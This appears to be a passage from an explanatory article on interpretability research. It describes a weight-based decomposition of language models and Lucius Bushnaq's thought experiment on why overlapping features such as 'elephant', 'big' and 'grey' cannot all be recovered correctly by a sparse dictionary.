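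The decomposition is also only approximately faithful. When the researchers kept just the pieces with nonzero importance, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training. A longer adversarial search finds combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal ruins the output. The average divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, but 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some weakness of this kind may be unavoidable, because many tiny contributions can add up if an adversary selects them carefully, but Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible. They report the same absence of splitting in a smaller language model and in toy networks, but have not tried a model larger than 67 million parameters.

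The pieces are useful for small edits. One piece is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When the researchers kept its reading vector but replaced its writing vector with one that promotes the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. Still, the edit shows that a piece's reading vector can act as a detector while its writing vector separately determines the effect.

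### Features that do not form a dictionary

Lucius Bushnaq, that work's first author, has a more basic reason for starting from the weights. SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of the model's features, each multiplied by its strength. Bushnaq argues that this does not follow even if every feature has a direction and the network can read each feature's strength with a dot product.

The argument uses an imaginary model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. The dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some parts of the network use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others use a single attribute, such as furriness to predict that an animal may cause allergies. The size attribute may also apply to houses and economies. All 1,050 features, the 1,000 animals and the 50 attributes,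 are therefore real in the sense that some part of the network uses them.

An example with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let "big" be (1, 0), "grey" be (0, 1) and "elephant" be (0.8, 0.6), so that the activation for an elephant is also (0.8, 0.6).

| | Elephant | Big | Grey | Sum of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths that the network reads | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Animals only | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
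| Attributes only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The strengths in the first row are the ones the network uses, but they add up to twice the activation. A dictionary has to reconstruct the activation, so some of its strengths must be wrong. A sparse dictionary would probably produce the second row, in which "big" is off on elephants even though the network reads it at 0.8. This resembles absorption, but here no dictionary with these three directions could have the right values, however it was trained.

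The choice of dictionary also affects how complicated the network looks. If a diagram contains only the animals, a mechanism that reads size needs connections to 1,000 units. If it contains only the attributes, the mechanism for facts about elephants needs connections to 50 units. Halving all the strengths makes both kinds of mechanism look complicated.

The main objection is that such a model has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is just its attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and "elephant" is a combination like "blue square". The model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Bushnaq replies that one can equally describe any network by its neurons, but that does not make it easy to understand. Some combinations matter because the network has mechanisms that read them. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny"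 to "elephant". With 50 attributes, the addition shifts the reading of either feature by only about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$.

Another objection is that further training can add attributes. Suppose the model learns the Scrabble score of each animal's name as a new attribute. Older mechanisms would still read the old combination for "elephant", while newer ones would read a combination that includes the score. Giving both combinations the same label would be misleading. Bushnaq accepts this but points out that an ordinary feature direction can also drift during training, so a good method should show two related directions in either case.

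Critics also hold that a realistic model would give each animal its own direction, separate from its attributes. Bushnaq tentatively suggests that the problem would remain if half of a 100-dimensional space held the attributes and the other half held a random vector for each animal. But a suitable dictionary does exist in that version, made up of the 50 attributes and, for each animal, only the random part of its direction. Scaled by the strengths that the network reads, these vectors add up to exactly the activation. The dictionary isn't sparse, since an elephant activates up to 50 attributes as well as its own latent, so an SAE would be unlikely to find it. The argument is therefore strongest when animals have no directions of their own. Otherwise, it counts against sparse dictionaries more than against dictionaries in general.

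Decomposing the weights avoids the conflict because the pieces must add up to the weights, not the activation. One piece can read "elephant" as 1 and another can read "big" as 0.8 from the same activation. Bushnaq guesses that language models often contain overlapping features of this kind, since there is little reason for separate mechanisms to share one dictionary. The elephant model is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how common such features are.
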